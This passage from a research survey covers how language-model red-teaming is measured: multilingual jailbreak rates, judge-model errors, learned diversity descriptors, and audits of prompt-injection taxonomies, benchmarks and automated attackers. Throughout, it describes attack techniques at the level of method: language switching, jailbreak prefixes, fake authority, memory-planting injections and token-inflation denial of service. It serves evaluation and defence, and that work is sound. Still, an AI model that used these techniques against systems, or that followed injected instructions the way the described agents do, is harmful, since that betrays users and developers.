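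The 2023 data show a different kind of interaction. Deng and colleagues repeated their test with a well-known English jailbreak text in front of each translated request. Moving from English to the other nine languages multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer from GPT-4 by about 6.6 without the jailbreak text and by about 1.7 with it. But the gap in percentage points grew from 5.0 to 12.5, because the jailbreak text had raised all the rates. Whether the change of language and the jailbreak text "reinforce each other" depends on the scale, so a report should give all four rates.

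The evidence on risk categories is more mixed. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Korean lowered the harm score in all four risk areas, by between 7.9 points (weapons of mass destruction and explosives) and 12.9 points (leaks of sensitive information). That looks like an effect of language alone. Yong and colleagues sorted their requests into 16 topics and found low-resource languages more effective than the others in 15. The exception was child sexual abuse material, where mid-resource languages were equally effective because of Thai.

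The joint test by the international network of AI safety institutes found more variation between categories. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, with people checking the answers. Averaged over languages, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. Resistance to jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili only about half of the answers were acceptable for at least one model. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, scoring 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

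An English-only test would therefore have understated the jailbreaking risk and overstated the privacy risk. The privacy figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the best of nine languages will look good partly by luck and the published results come from a single run. The exercise also listed jailbreaking as a harm although it is an attack style, so part of this variation should be attributed to style. The case for testing language together with style is stronger than the case for testing every language with every risk category, which would divide the same budget among many more cells.

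### Mixed-language prompts

A prompt may also mix languages either to disguise a request or because its writer normally communicates that way. *Going PLACES* (2026), which studies red-teaming of image generators in the Global South, notes that many people there combine a local language with English or French in everyday communication. An attack method by Yoo and colleagues, by contrast, combines up to ten languages word by word, which nobody does in conversation. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites this method as producing 46.7% more successful attacks than English.

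In their own, more controlled experiment, they split each of 190 requests into the instruction (such as "write a script") and the harmful content, then translated one part into Chinese or Spanish and left the other in English. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, the choice of part changed the refusal rate by about 5 points in three of four comparisons, none of them significant after correction for multiple tests. On Mistral Small 4 the difference was 13.7 points in Spanish, and on GPT-5.4-mini it was less than 2. Because the two parts differ in length, the choice also changed how much of the request was translated.

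Akinode and colleagues compared prompts written wholly in an African language with versions that mixed in English. Models gave fewer confused replies to the mixed prompts, but the average attack success rate also fell for all six models in their results, by 0.9 to 7.9 points. Mixing in English seems to help models understand the request, which some then comply with and others refuse. Mixed prompts are worth including where users write that way, though there is less reason to expect them to be the strongest attack.

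### How judge errors create and hide gaps

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10% in both English and another language. The judge raises no false alarms, but it catches 90% of failures in English and 60% in the other language. The measured rates are 9% and 6%, and the other language looks a third safer. In general, if p is the true failure rate, s the share of failures the judge catches and f the share of safe answers it wrongly marks as failures, then

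measured rate = s · p + f · (1 − p).

The same judge can produce quite different pictures:

| True rates (English, other) | False alarms (English, other) | Measured rates (English, other) |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | 0%, 0% | 9%, 6% |
| 10%, 15% | 0%, 0% | 9%, 9% |
| 10%, 10% | 0%, 10% | 9%, 15% |

The second row hides a real gap, and the third makes the other language look much worse although there is no difference. Most answers are safe, so even with a modest false-alarm rate, false alarms can outnumber missed failures.

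Errors of this size are realistic. In the joint test, the judge model disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and less than 5% in four of the ten languages. The Japanese figure exceeds the largest gap between English and any other language. Vij and colleagues used the human labels for their safety results, but a cheaper exercise would have relied on the judge. In the most common disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway, which is a missed failure like those in the first two rows.

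In *TukaBench*, GPT-4.1 classified answers as "jailbroken", "refused" or "deflected", and agreed with the majority of three native speakers on 80% of answers in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Newer judges did only slightly better, with average agreement over six languages of 68% for Claude Opus 5 and 70% for Gemini 3.5, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1. Lee and colleagues found that the best panel of three judges for their original English prompts did much worse on the Korean versions with Korean settings. They chose a panel that performed reasonably on all four versions of the prompts. A human check on 97 tasks confirmed the direction of the Korean effect for all five models checked, but the effect was statistically significant for only two.

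A single reliability figure for all languages hides this problem. A judge that catches 90% of failures in one language and 60% in another catches 75% on average, which might look good enough. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that pool their checks across languages.

The scoring rule can create a gap between languages even with a perfect judge. Across all 16 models and all its monolingual prompts, *TukaBench* shows almost the same success rate in English (15.8%) and African languages (17.2%). But refusals were less common in African languages (62.7%, against 78.1% in English), and deflections, mostly replies that missed the point of the request, were more common (20.1%, against 6.1%). *Minionese* (2026) counts any reply that its classifier doesn't label a refusal as a success. If deflections counted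 as successes under such a rule, the *TukaBench* rates would be 21.9% for English and 37.3% for African languages, and the gap would grow from 1.4 points to 15.4. Counting only harmful answers can instead make a model look safe because it doesn't understand the request. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "robustness-by-failure". This apparent safety may disappear when a later version understands the language better, so testers should report refusals, harmful answers and confused answers separately.

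Some researchers, including Deng and colleagues, translate responses into English before judging them. This avoids the judge's weakness in other languages but adds the translator's errors, which also vary by language. Alternatively, people can label a sample in each language to estimate s, the share of failures the judge catches, and f, the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. The corrected failure rate is then p = (m − f) / (s − f), where m is the measured rate. The sample has to be fairly large. Among 250 answers with a true failure rate of 10%, only about 25 are failures, so an estimate that the judge catches 60% of them has a margin of error of about 19 points. With no false alarms, a measured rate of 6% could then mean a true rate from about 8% to 15%.

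## Descriptors learned from data

In every grid discussed so far, someone chose the axes before the first attack. Researchers can instead compute a descriptor from the data that a search collects. Most of the evidence on this approach comes from robotics, with some from games and sound synthesis. Simulated trials take few resources in these fields, so it's easier to isolate the effect of a descriptor there than in red-teaming.

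### Alignment between descriptor and goal

A descriptor is aligned with the goal of a search if finding something new by that descriptor also tends to lead to higher scores. *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (2015) showed that alignment affects how well quality-diversity algorithms perform. *Quality Diversity*, which expands on that work, gives the example of a robot in a maze, where the descriptor is the robot's final position. A robot that keeps reaching new positions will eventually reach the exit, even if nothing rewards it for getting closer.

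Two signs of good alignment are that each descriptor value goes with a narrow range of scores and that neighbouring values have similar best scores. Final position in a maze shows both. Risk category does poorly on the first, because attacks labelled "fraud" can draw anything from a refusal to full assistance. The second hardly applies, because fraud, hate and self-harm have no natural order and so no neighbours.

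Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, ran MAP-Elites in one maze with three descriptors. The search solved the maze within 200,000 trials when the descriptor was the robot's final position, but needed about 900,000 when it was the average readings from the robot's laser range sensors. The third descriptor, based on how often the robot's bumpers touched something, was ineffective. A robot can bump into walls often or rarely in any part of the maze, so filling a grid with different contact rates doesn't bring it closer to the exit.

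The same descriptor can also suit one task better than another. Pierrot, Flajolet and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization*, used final position as the descriptor in two tasks. In Point-Maze, an agent must find its way out of a maze. In Ant-Trap, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running forward but starts in front of a dead end formed by three walls. Their algorithm makes some changes to raise the score and others to make the collection more varied. They also tested each kind of change alone (higher is better in both columns).

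| Changes made | Point-Maze | Ant-Trap |
|---|---|---|
| For score and for variety | −24 | 1540 |
| For variety only | −36 | 1014 |
| For score only | −128 | 1139 |

Variety alone came close to the full method in Point-Maze but did worst of the three in Ant-Trap. Another method, which adds an exploration bonus, reached a wide range of final positions in Ant-Trap but also scored only 1014. Pierrot and colleagues call the descriptor "not fully aligned" with the score, which doesn't mean the two are unrelated. The robot has to get past the walls to reach distant positions ahead, but new positions off to the side earn it nothing.

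A descriptor that matches the goal doesn't guarantee success either. In a third task, a maze for the four-legged robot, final position again matches the goal, but searching for variety alone scored −59, compared with −1 for the full method.

A red-teaming search could go wrong in the same way if its axes were prompt length and number of paragraphs, because it could fill the grid with prompts that the target refuses. But the best-aligned descriptor isn't necessarily the most useful. Sorting attacks by the harmfulness of the response would align the descriptor almost perfectly with the goal without separating one kind of attack from another. According to *Quality Diversity*, most published applications use unaligned descriptors, because the variety people care about usually has little to do with the score. The paper proposes driving a search with several descriptors at once. A red-teamer could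 keep one archive sorted by risk category for the report, and another sorted by how fully the target complied, to supply parents for new attacks.

### AURORA step by step

AURORA is a robotics algorithm that learns its descriptor during the search. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, describe how it works:

1. Try a batch of solutions and record raw data from each. In one task this is a colour picture of the robot at the end of the trial, which amounts to 12,288 numbers.
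2. Compress the data with an encoder. The encoder is half of an autoencoder, a neural network that reduces its input to a few numbers (ten by default) and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Those ten numbers are the descriptor.
3. Store a solution if its descriptor is far enough from its nearest neighbour in the archive, or if it performs better than similar solutions. A minimum distance d replaces the grid.
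4. Alter some of the stored solutions to make new ones, and repeat.
5. At growing intervals (iterations 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on), train the encoder further on the raw data from everything in the archive.
6. Recompute all the stored descriptors with the updated encoder. Periodically empty the archive and add the solutions back one by one, dropping any that are now too close to others.

Retraining can stretch or shrink all the distances, so no fixed value of d would work for long. AURORA adjusts it at each iteration:

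d ← d · (1 + K · (n − N)),

where n is the number of stored solutions, N is the number wanted and K is a small constant. If the archive holds 10,500 solutions, the aim is 10,000 and K is 0.0001, then d rises by 5% and fewer new solutions qualify. Go-Explore, an algorithm for Atari games, does something similar without an encoder. It shrinks screenshots of the game and adjusts their resolution until the number of distinct images is about right, so it learns only the grain.

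Grillotti and Cully compared AURORA with a version that used a hand-made descriptor, the final position of a robot or a puck it pushed. They ran each version 20 times on three simulated tasks, then sorted the results into a 40 × 40 grid of final positions. AURORA filled nearly as much of this grid as the version with the hand-made descriptor, which was designed to fill it.

AURORA did better on features that the hand-made descriptor ignored. When the researchers sorted a six-legged robot's results by the final tilt of its body, AURORA covered significantly more angles, and some runs found ways to roll the robot onto its back. With a descriptor of only two numbers, it covered fewer body angles than with larger descriptors. In air hockey, where the raw data was the puck's whole path, AURORA found more varied routes to the same final spot. However, its best solution for each spot used more energy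 on average, probably because it spread its search over many routes.

The researchers had still made some of the choices themselves. In a second study, *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories*, Grillotti and Cully (2022) point out that a picture taken from a suitable camera angle at the end of a trial leaves out the rest of the trial and all other views. They therefore gave AURORA the robot's whole movement, as 18 measurements taken 30 times over three seconds. They compared AURORA with three hand-made descriptors, for reaching different places, walking in different ways and rolling onto the back.

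Each hand-made descriptor covered more than AURORA on the task it was made for. On other tasks, the hand-made descriptors did no better than AURORA and often did worse. For example, AURORA found a way to roll the robot onto its back, but the searches designed for places and for walking did not. If this carries over to red-teaming, the better choice is a hand-made descriptor when testers know which differences matter and a learned one otherwise.

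### Tests from 2025

Coiffard and colleagues used AURORA to look for a single best solution instead of a varied collection. On a simulated two-legged walker, AURORA's median best score was 2,532, compared with 3,809 for a MAP-Elites search with a hand-made descriptor of foot contacts. A modified AURORA reached 5,115, 34% above the hand-made version. But in the maze described earlier, the original AURORA needed 1.5 times as many trials as the hand-made descriptor, and the modified one needed three times as many.

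The first modification addresses a bias towards early finds. At the start of a run, most solutions are poor and resemble one another, and the encoder learns to tell them apart. When the search later finds new kinds of solution, the encoder may confine them to a small part of the descriptor space, where the search is likely to discard them as near-duplicates. At regular intervals, the modified version therefore deletes a random selection of about 95% of the archive, but always keeps the best solution. The second modification trains the encoder to place solutions with similar scores close together. The deletions helped in mazes but made no clear difference to walking and running. The second modification helped with walking and running but not in mazes.

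Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, searched for synthesised sounds using a grid of 100 × 100 cells. The hand-made axes were two standard measures of a sound's spectrum. For the learned axes, either an autoencoder or principal component analysis (PCA) reduced 96 other audio features to two numbers. PCA finds the directions in which data vary most. Diversity in this table is the average distance between stored sounds.

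| Axes | Own grid filled | Hand-made grid filled | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, fixed | 74% | 23% | 0.512 |
| PCA, retrained during the search | 42% | 21% | 0.514 |
| Autoencoder, fixed | 56% | 16% | 0.297 |
| Autoencoder, retrained during the search | 51% | 22% | 0.343 |
| Hand-made | 88% | 88% | 0.148 |

Jónsson and colleagues conclude that learned axes lead to far more diverse sounds. But their diversity score appears to use the same 96 features that the learned axes came from, which gives those axes an advantage. The order reverses on the hand-made grid, where the roughly 7,400 sounds in the fixed PCA archive fill only about 2,300 cells. Each descriptor did well by its own measure, as QDRT did on the fixed axes it was trained to fill.

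No panel of listeners compared the collections, so we don't know which one people would find more varied. The researchers noticed more noise in the sounds from the hand-made grid. They also found the autoencoder's sounds less challenging to listen to than PCA's, although the autoencoder's scored lower on diversity. The hand-made axes may not have been a very strong baseline, because the researchers chose them by ranking common audio measures on how much they varied and how little they overlapped.

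Retraining PCA during the search left diversity unchanged and cut coverage from 74% to 42%. After retraining, sounds that had occupied separate cells could compete for the same one.

### Embeddings and clusters for text

For text, the raw data can be the prompt and the encoder can be an embedding model. This is a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. A search can then store a new attack only if it is far enough from those already stored, as AURORA does. Alternatively, it can group the attacks into clusters and treat each cluster as a cell. K-means is a common clustering method. It places k centres, assigns each attack to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its attacks, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

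A variant of MAP-Elites builds its cells with k-means. Grillotti and Cully explain that it needs example behaviours to do this, and otherwise uses points spread evenly over the descriptor space. Even spreading works badly for data such as pictures, because nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like noise and the real pictures end up in a few cells. Embeddings probably have the same problem, since most possible lists of numbers don't correspond to any sentence.

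The clusters therefore have to come from example attacks, and any imbalance in the examples affects them. K-means minimises the total squared distance between the attacks and their cluster centres. If 900 of 1,000 attacks are phishing requests, most of that distance may come from phishing, so k-means may split phishing into several clusters and put all the rare types into one or two.

Another problem is that two attacks can be far apart in topic or wording but use the same strategy. For example, a fraud attack that uses role play might be at an embedding distance of 0.1 from a fraud attack that asks directly, and 0.6 from a self-harm attack that uses role play. If the minimum distance is 0.2, the archive can keep only one of the two fraud attacks, although their strategies differ, but it can keep both role plays, which use the same strategy.

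Evolutionary computing has a similar problem, which *Quality Diversity* calls genetic aliasing. Solutions with different genomes may behave alike, so a search for varied genomes may not find varied behaviour. In red-teaming, the prompt corresponds to the genome and the target's response to the behaviour.

The mathematics in Grillotti and Cully's second study helps to show what a descriptor can miss. If s is the raw data and b is a descriptor computed from it, then

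H(s) = H(b) + H(s | b),

where H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits. The last term is the variety that the descriptor leaves out. Suppose there are four topics and two tricks, which makes eight kinds of attack, or 3 bits. A descriptor that records only the topic can reach at most 2 bits. A search that uses one trick on all four topics already reaches this maximum, although it hasn't tried half of the kinds.

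Testers can reduce the mismatch by embedding something other than the prompt, such as the response, the target's internal activations or a short description of the attack method with the topic removed. They could also train the encoder to recognise strategies. Coiffard and colleagues train theirs on groups of three solutions, a reference a, a similar solution p and a dissimilar one n, and penalise the encoder unless

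distance(a, p) + m < distance(a, n),

where m is a margin. They define similarity by score. A red-teamer could instead choose p to be the same trick on another topic and n to be another trick on the same topic, so that the encoder learns to ignore topic. But someone then has to decide which attacks use the same trick, which brings back a hand-made list of attack styles in the form of training labels. Descriptions of the method have the same weakness, since whoever writes them decides what counts as method.

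Testers can check what an existing embedding model captures by rewriting some attacks to change only the topic and others to change only the style. If changing the topic moves attacks much further in the embedding space than changing the style does, the model is mainly a topic descriptor.

### Categories that the search generates

Clusters don't come with names that a safety team can use. A language model could group the attacks found so far and describe each group. The search could then generate attacks that fit those descriptions. The model could also propose categories before any attack exists.

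Red-teamers have practical reasons to want a list that can grow. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview-based account of how organisations run red-teaming, reports that defence teams often strengthen a system in advance against the risks in a known taxonomy, so attacks from those categories have less effect. It also describes pressure on testers to produce something new. One tester said that organisers had told the red team to devise new strategies and avoid reusing old ones. This pressure leaves testers less time to test known weaknesses thoroughly. A search that stores only attacks unlike its earlier ones could have the same problem.

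*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a public red-teaming exercise and responds to the criticism that in-house teams favour developers' harm categories over ones users might name. Using a language model to group attacks written by other language models won't necessarily fix this, because those attacks may not include the harms users would name. Members of the public could identify some of the missing harms.

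A search can adapt or learn in other ways while its categories stay fixed. *CART* (2026), an adaptive red-teaming method, places its test cases in a matrix of fixed risk categories and nine fixed capability categories. Bendib and colleagues search a learned space of robot behaviours but specify the descriptor for each environment themselves. A language-model attacker that fills a hand-made grid has likewise learned from data how to write attacks, but not how to sort them.

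It is harder to show that generated categories reveal failures a fixed list would miss. In the robot experiments, the researchers could recognise the rolls as a new kind of behaviour because they had written a separate test for them, but nobody has a complete list of a language model's failures to check against. If the same model proposes a category, classifies it as new and judges the attacks, it may only be renaming a known kind of attack. For example, "fictional supervisor" and "pretend authorisation" could describe the same attack.

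A fair test would give a fixed-list search and a category-generating search the same attacker, target and budget. People who didn't know which search had found each attack would sort the successful attacks into kinds, and the researchers would count the kinds that only one search had found. The number of categories generated is poor evidence by itself, because a language model can produce any number of names on request. A good fixed list may be hard to beat, as *AutoPI*'s results with a list of techniques suggest.

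### Choices that remain

A learned descriptor still depends on human choices, but they are harder to see than a list of headings. People select the raw data, the size of the descriptor, the training objective, the measure of distance, and the number of clusters or stored attacks. Coiffard and colleagues illustrate the effect of the training objective with handwritten digits. An autoencoder trained to rebuild the images gave a lot of space to 0s and 1s, which are easy to rebuild, and crowded 5s, 6s and 8s into smaller areas. An archive based on those distances could keep several slightly different 0s but discard either a 5 or an 8 because they were too close together.

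The same could happen with languages in an encoder for attacks. If the encoder handles Zulu poorly, Zulu prompts with quite different requests may land close together and compete, while minor variations in English count as new kinds of attack.

The encoder's training data also limits what it can distinguish. When the first example of an unfamiliar attack arrives, the encoder can describe it only with features learned from other attacks. Retraining may later let it distinguish the new type, but only if the search stored that first example. Similarly, Jónsson and colleagues point out that earlier searches that used a pre-trained classifier's labels as cells may be confined to the classifier's existing categories and miss really new ones.

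Learned descriptors also make archives harder to compare. Two runs can produce different encoders, and the encoder within a run changes whenever it is retrained, so 60% coverage in two different months may refer to different spaces. Grillotti and Cully avoid this by searching with the learned descriptor and measuring coverage on a fixed, hand-made grid. Red-teamers could do the same, using a learned descriptor to decide which attacks to store and a fixed list of categories to report them. They should then read the attacks that fit none of the categories, since a search based on the list would probably have missed them.

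## Audits of taxonomies, benchmarks and attackers

A team can use a fixed list of categories to compare its own runs over time, but comparing different teams' benchmarks and attackers requires a list that covers all their attacks. The most detailed comparisons concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. If the agent follows them, it may do something that neither its user nor its developer wanted.

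### Sorting injections by construction

In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections with a single axis, which they call construction. It classifies injections by how the attacker builds the planted text, regardless of what the text requests or how it reaches the model.

Damianakis and Psounis sorted the categories of 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes by how an attack is constructed. They found that most schemes spread construction methods across categories based on something else. Some schemes group attacks by delivery channel, others by the attacker's access to the model, the stage of the attack, or the kind of security it breaks. The lists from NIST, MITRE and OWASP, three bodies that publish security guidance, have little in common beyond separating direct injections, which a user types, from indirect ones, which arrive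 in other material. Damianakis and Psounis also surveyed more than 20 public datasets and found that none used a standard set of attack categories.

A list with the headings "email", "data theft" and "claimed authority" mixes delivery, goal and construction. An email that claims authority in order to steal data fits all three, so the heading its success is counted under depends on the labeller's habits.

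An uneven mix of techniques can mislead even when every attack has a clear label. Suppose claims of authority succeed 40% of the time and encoded text 10% of the time, whatever the goal. If 80% of a benchmark's data-theft attacks claim authority and 20% use encoded text, the success rate for data theft is 34%. If its payment-fraud attacks have the opposite mix, their success rate is 16%. A developer would conclude that the agent is about twice as vulnerable to data theft, although the goal makes no difference.

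PIAtlas treats what a model does before it acts on a text as six decisions, and each class of attack changes the part of the text that one decision depends on. These are the classes in the version that *AutoPI* uses:

| What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | 7 | 26 |
| Its apparent source | 5 | 14 |
| How easily a filter or person can read it | 8 | 29 |
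| The reason to comply, such as authority or urgency | 7 | 32 |
| The situation, such as a role or a story | 4 | 13 |
| The form of the response | 3 | 18 |

By definition, the classes don't overlap, but attacks often combine them. The median hand-picked attack template uses three techniques from two classes. PIAtlas therefore divides the ways of building an attack, and one attack can count towards several of them.

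To test whether the PIAtlas classes reflect anything in the attacks, Damianakis and Psounis instructed an embedding model to represent how a text is built instead of what it requests, then clustered the attacks without using the labels. The clusters' agreement with PIAtlas was about halfway between chance and a perfect match, and clearly better than without the instruction. So the classes aren't arbitrary, but someone else could divide the same attacks quite differently.

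The usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of this taxonomy's six classes. Compared with the attacks in curated datasets, those in a public competition against a live defence relied much more on faking the source of a text, disguising it and applying social pressure.

### Three benchmarks on one matrix

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) covers jailbreaks as well as prompt injection. The researchers used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers and merged them into 2,521 distinct attacks. One well-known attack appeared under 29 names, so names were a poor guide to variety. The researchers then built a taxonomy of 507 attack types, including 106 that no paper in the collection mentioned, and placed each type in a matrix of four targets and six techniques.

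They mapped three main benchmarks onto the matrix. HarmBench tests whether models produce harmful content, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents with indirect injections. A benchmark counts as covering a cell if it includes attacks of that kind, whether or not they succeed.

| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images or sound | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
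| Harmful output | HarmBench (partly) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partly) | – | – |
| Control of tools | – | – | – | – | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | – |
| Private information | – | – | – | – | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | – |
| Service disruption | – | – | – | – | – | – |

HarmBench shares no cells with InjecAgent or AgentDojo, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells. Iyer and colleagues' report that the three benchmarks have no cells in common is therefore only partly right. Together the three cover 6 of 24 cells, or 4 without the two where HarmBench has only a few methods. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which also test for harmful output, add no further cells.

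The empty bottom row is the most useful finding. One published attack made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens while their answers stayed correct. Another cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. All six benchmarks score the content of a response, so they would record a correct answer as a pass even if it was very expensive to generate. Adding a new category wouldn't fix this without a measure of cost or speed.

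The empty column for model internals matters less to developers whose models run on a company's servers, because several attacks in this category require access to a model's weights or activations, which outsiders don't have in that case.

### What 25% coverage depends on

The same covered cells can produce very different percentages:

| What we count | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 6 of 24 | 25% |
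| Targets with at least one covered cell | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Techniques with at least one covered cell | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Attack types in covered cells | 409 of 507 | 81% |

Iyer and colleagues give the last figure as about 80% and object, fairly, that it reflects where researchers have looked rather than which threats matter. The 25% figure also rests on a questionable assumption, that all 24 cells matter equally, when five of them contain no attack type.

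One of those five, indirect injection to obtain private information, is also one of the six covered cells. Iyer and colleagues attribute its emptiness to limits of their collection of papers. But InjecAgent alone has 544 test cases in this cell, so the taxonomy either omits these attacks or puts them in another cell.

Splitting a row or column can also raise the coverage, although the researchers argue that it can only lower it. If we split indirect injection into two columns, say emails and web pages, and the benchmarks test each one for both targets, they cover 8 of 28 cells, or 29%. But merging or splitting techniques cannot fill the service-disruption row, so that gap is much firmer evidence than the overall percentage.

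To check the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 reclassify 200 attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro had classified. The models agreed on the target for 94.5% of attacks, on the cell for 80.5% and on the exact type for 63.0%. Two human experts who independently labelled 115 attacks agreed on the cell for 86.1% and on the type for 70.4%. The models' most common disagreements were between obfuscation and persuasion, and between obfuscation and instructions. HarmBench covers all three for harmful output, so confusing them wouldn't much affect the number of covered cells.

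But this check doesn't test the benchmark audit, because the researchers placed each benchmark in the matrix by reading its documentation. Both models also received the same prompt and the same 24 cells, so their agreement doesn't show whether another reasonable matrix would have the same gaps.

PIAtlas finds more variety in agent benchmarks than the matrix does. The matrix puts every attack in InjecAgent and AgentDojo under one technique, indirect injection. PIAtlas treats indirect injection as a delivery method and finds two to four classes of construction in such benchmarks. Using only the matrix, a developer might replace AgentDojo because it tests a single technique. PIAtlas might lead them to keep it and add the missing constructions instead.

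### Nine properties of an injection

A document may ask the reader to send a report to some address. If the user told the agent to summarise the document, following that request is a failure. If the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it is the correct behaviour. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, therefore classify the planted text together with the user's task and the system around the agent. They use nine properties with two possible values each:

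- whether the system trusts the source
- whether the attack comes in one piece or several
- whether the user can see it
- whether a person can understand it without decoding or translating it
- whether it depends on a condition
- whether it tries to change the agent itself, for instance its memory
- whether it concerns the same topic as the user's request
- whether it tries to change which tools the agent uses or only the content it produces
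- whether it tries to disrupt the user's original task

Several of these concern delivery or goal, which PIAtlas leaves out. Every attack gets a separate value for each property, so including delivery and goal doesn't bring back the problem of mixed headings.

Chang and colleagues included a property only if no other property could express it and changing it affected which defences would work. For example, a defence that limits what untrusted text can make an agent do helps against an ordinary malicious email. It may fail against an email that plants a rule in the agent's memory, because the rule can return in a later session as trusted text.

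Nine properties with two values each give 144 pairs of values, such as "hidden" with "conditional". Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and found that most covered only a small part of the space. Even together, the benchmarks left about 19 pairs (13%) untested, mostly those involving the rarer values.

Covering pairs is a lenient standard. The nine properties have 512 complete combinations, but six well-chosen test cases can in principle include all 144 pairs. A set of benchmarks could therefore cover 87% of pairs and still omit nearly every complete combination, although many of those combinations may never occur in practice.

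The researchers also generated tests for missing categories, starting from 40 cases in AgentDojo's Workspace environment, which simulates office work. Their generator took an existing case and changed the planted text or other permitted parts to match a requested set of values. The new versions led to successful attacks that the original cases hadn't produced, and revealed differences in how well the agent completed the user's task.

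This is better evidence of a real gap than an empty cell, since the attacks that belong in an empty cell might all fail. However, every new version also gives the attacker another attempt with new wording. To attribute the extra successes to the new categories, we would need to compare them with the successes from an equal number of rewrites that keep the original categories.

### Attackers compared by technique

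AutoPI, the attacker that works through the techniques listed in PIAtlas, comes from the same two researchers as PIAtlas. They compared it with three recent attackers on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the attack. Climbing the Hill trains an attacker model against increasingly robust targets. AutoDojo uses a language model to optimise injections for each target and needs no training.

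| | AutoPI | PIMiner | Climbing the Hill | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken at equal cost | 42.9% | 57.3% | 84.1% | not run on all |
| Classes with a success, of 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Techniques with a success, of 34 | 31 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| Sub-techniques with a success, of 132 | 78 | 48 | 38 | 38 |
| Techniques in a sample of 98 successes | 22.9 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 18.9 |
| Average embedding distance in that sample | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

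All rows except the first come from longer runs, in which the researchers gave each attacker as many attempts as they could afford. AutoDojo doesn't support the hardest group of scenarios. At equal cost, it broke at most 62.2% of the others, compared with 73.6% for AutoPI.

AutoPI succeeded with 91% of the techniques, and no rival succeeded with more than 65%. Ranking the attackers by success rate nearly reverses the order. Climbing the Hill succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI, but more than 99% of its successful attacks claimed some kind of authority. Three techniques worked for a rival but not for AutoPI, so the four attackers together succeeded with all 34. A developer using only one attacker would have missed between 3 and 13 techniques that work against the model. The Gemini attacker's better results when confined to one technique also suggest that general searches can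 miss techniques that work.

How finely attacks are divided matters here as much as in the benchmark audit. AutoPI ties with PIMiner and Climbing the Hill at the level of classes, and leads only at the level of techniques and sub-techniques.

AutoPI's lead also shrinks when the methods are compared on equal numbers of successes. In samples of 98, its count falls from 31 techniques to 22.9, while PIMiner's falls only from 22 to 20.4. Much of AutoPI's advantage must therefore come from techniques that appear in few of its successes. AutoPI is meant to find rare techniques, but a count based on one or two examples is sensitive to labelling errors. If a labeller wrongly sees a technique in one text out of 200, we should expect two false examples among 400 successes. Such errors may well help PIMiner and Climbing the Hill more than AutoPI, since those two had more successes and more labels per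 attack.

### Scoring AutoPI on its own list

*AutoPI* reduces the bias towards its own list of techniques by ignoring which technique each attack was meant to use. It labelled every successful text with three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5, none of which included the attacker's identity, and counted a technique if it appeared in the labels from at least two calls.

These labels also show how often a finished attack matches its prescribed category. Among the successful attacks from AutoPI's pass through the list, 85% matched the intended class, 78% the intended technique and 73% the intended sub-technique. Recording these attacks under their prescribed labels would therefore have assigned the wrong technique to more than a fifth of them.

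Blind labelling doesn't remove all of the advantage, because the attacker model and the labelling model still use the same definitions. A competing method that finds a technique outside those definitions scores no higher for it.

AutoPI and PIMiner are close on embedding distance, which does not depend on the list. AutoPI is slightly ahead with the researchers' main encoder, which they instructed to represent rhetorical strategy. With a second encoder and no such instruction, PIMiner scores 0.53 and AutoPI about 0.49. AutoDojo is last with both encoders.

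If we exclude the scenarios that AutoPI's fixed starting attack breaks, AutoPI leads with both encoders, by 0.52 to 0.44 with the main one. All 98 of its successes in those scenarios use the same template. They don't measure how well AutoPI searches, so it makes sense to exclude them when comparing search methods. A developer who wants to train a model on the attacks should include them, because they would be among the attacks the developer receives.

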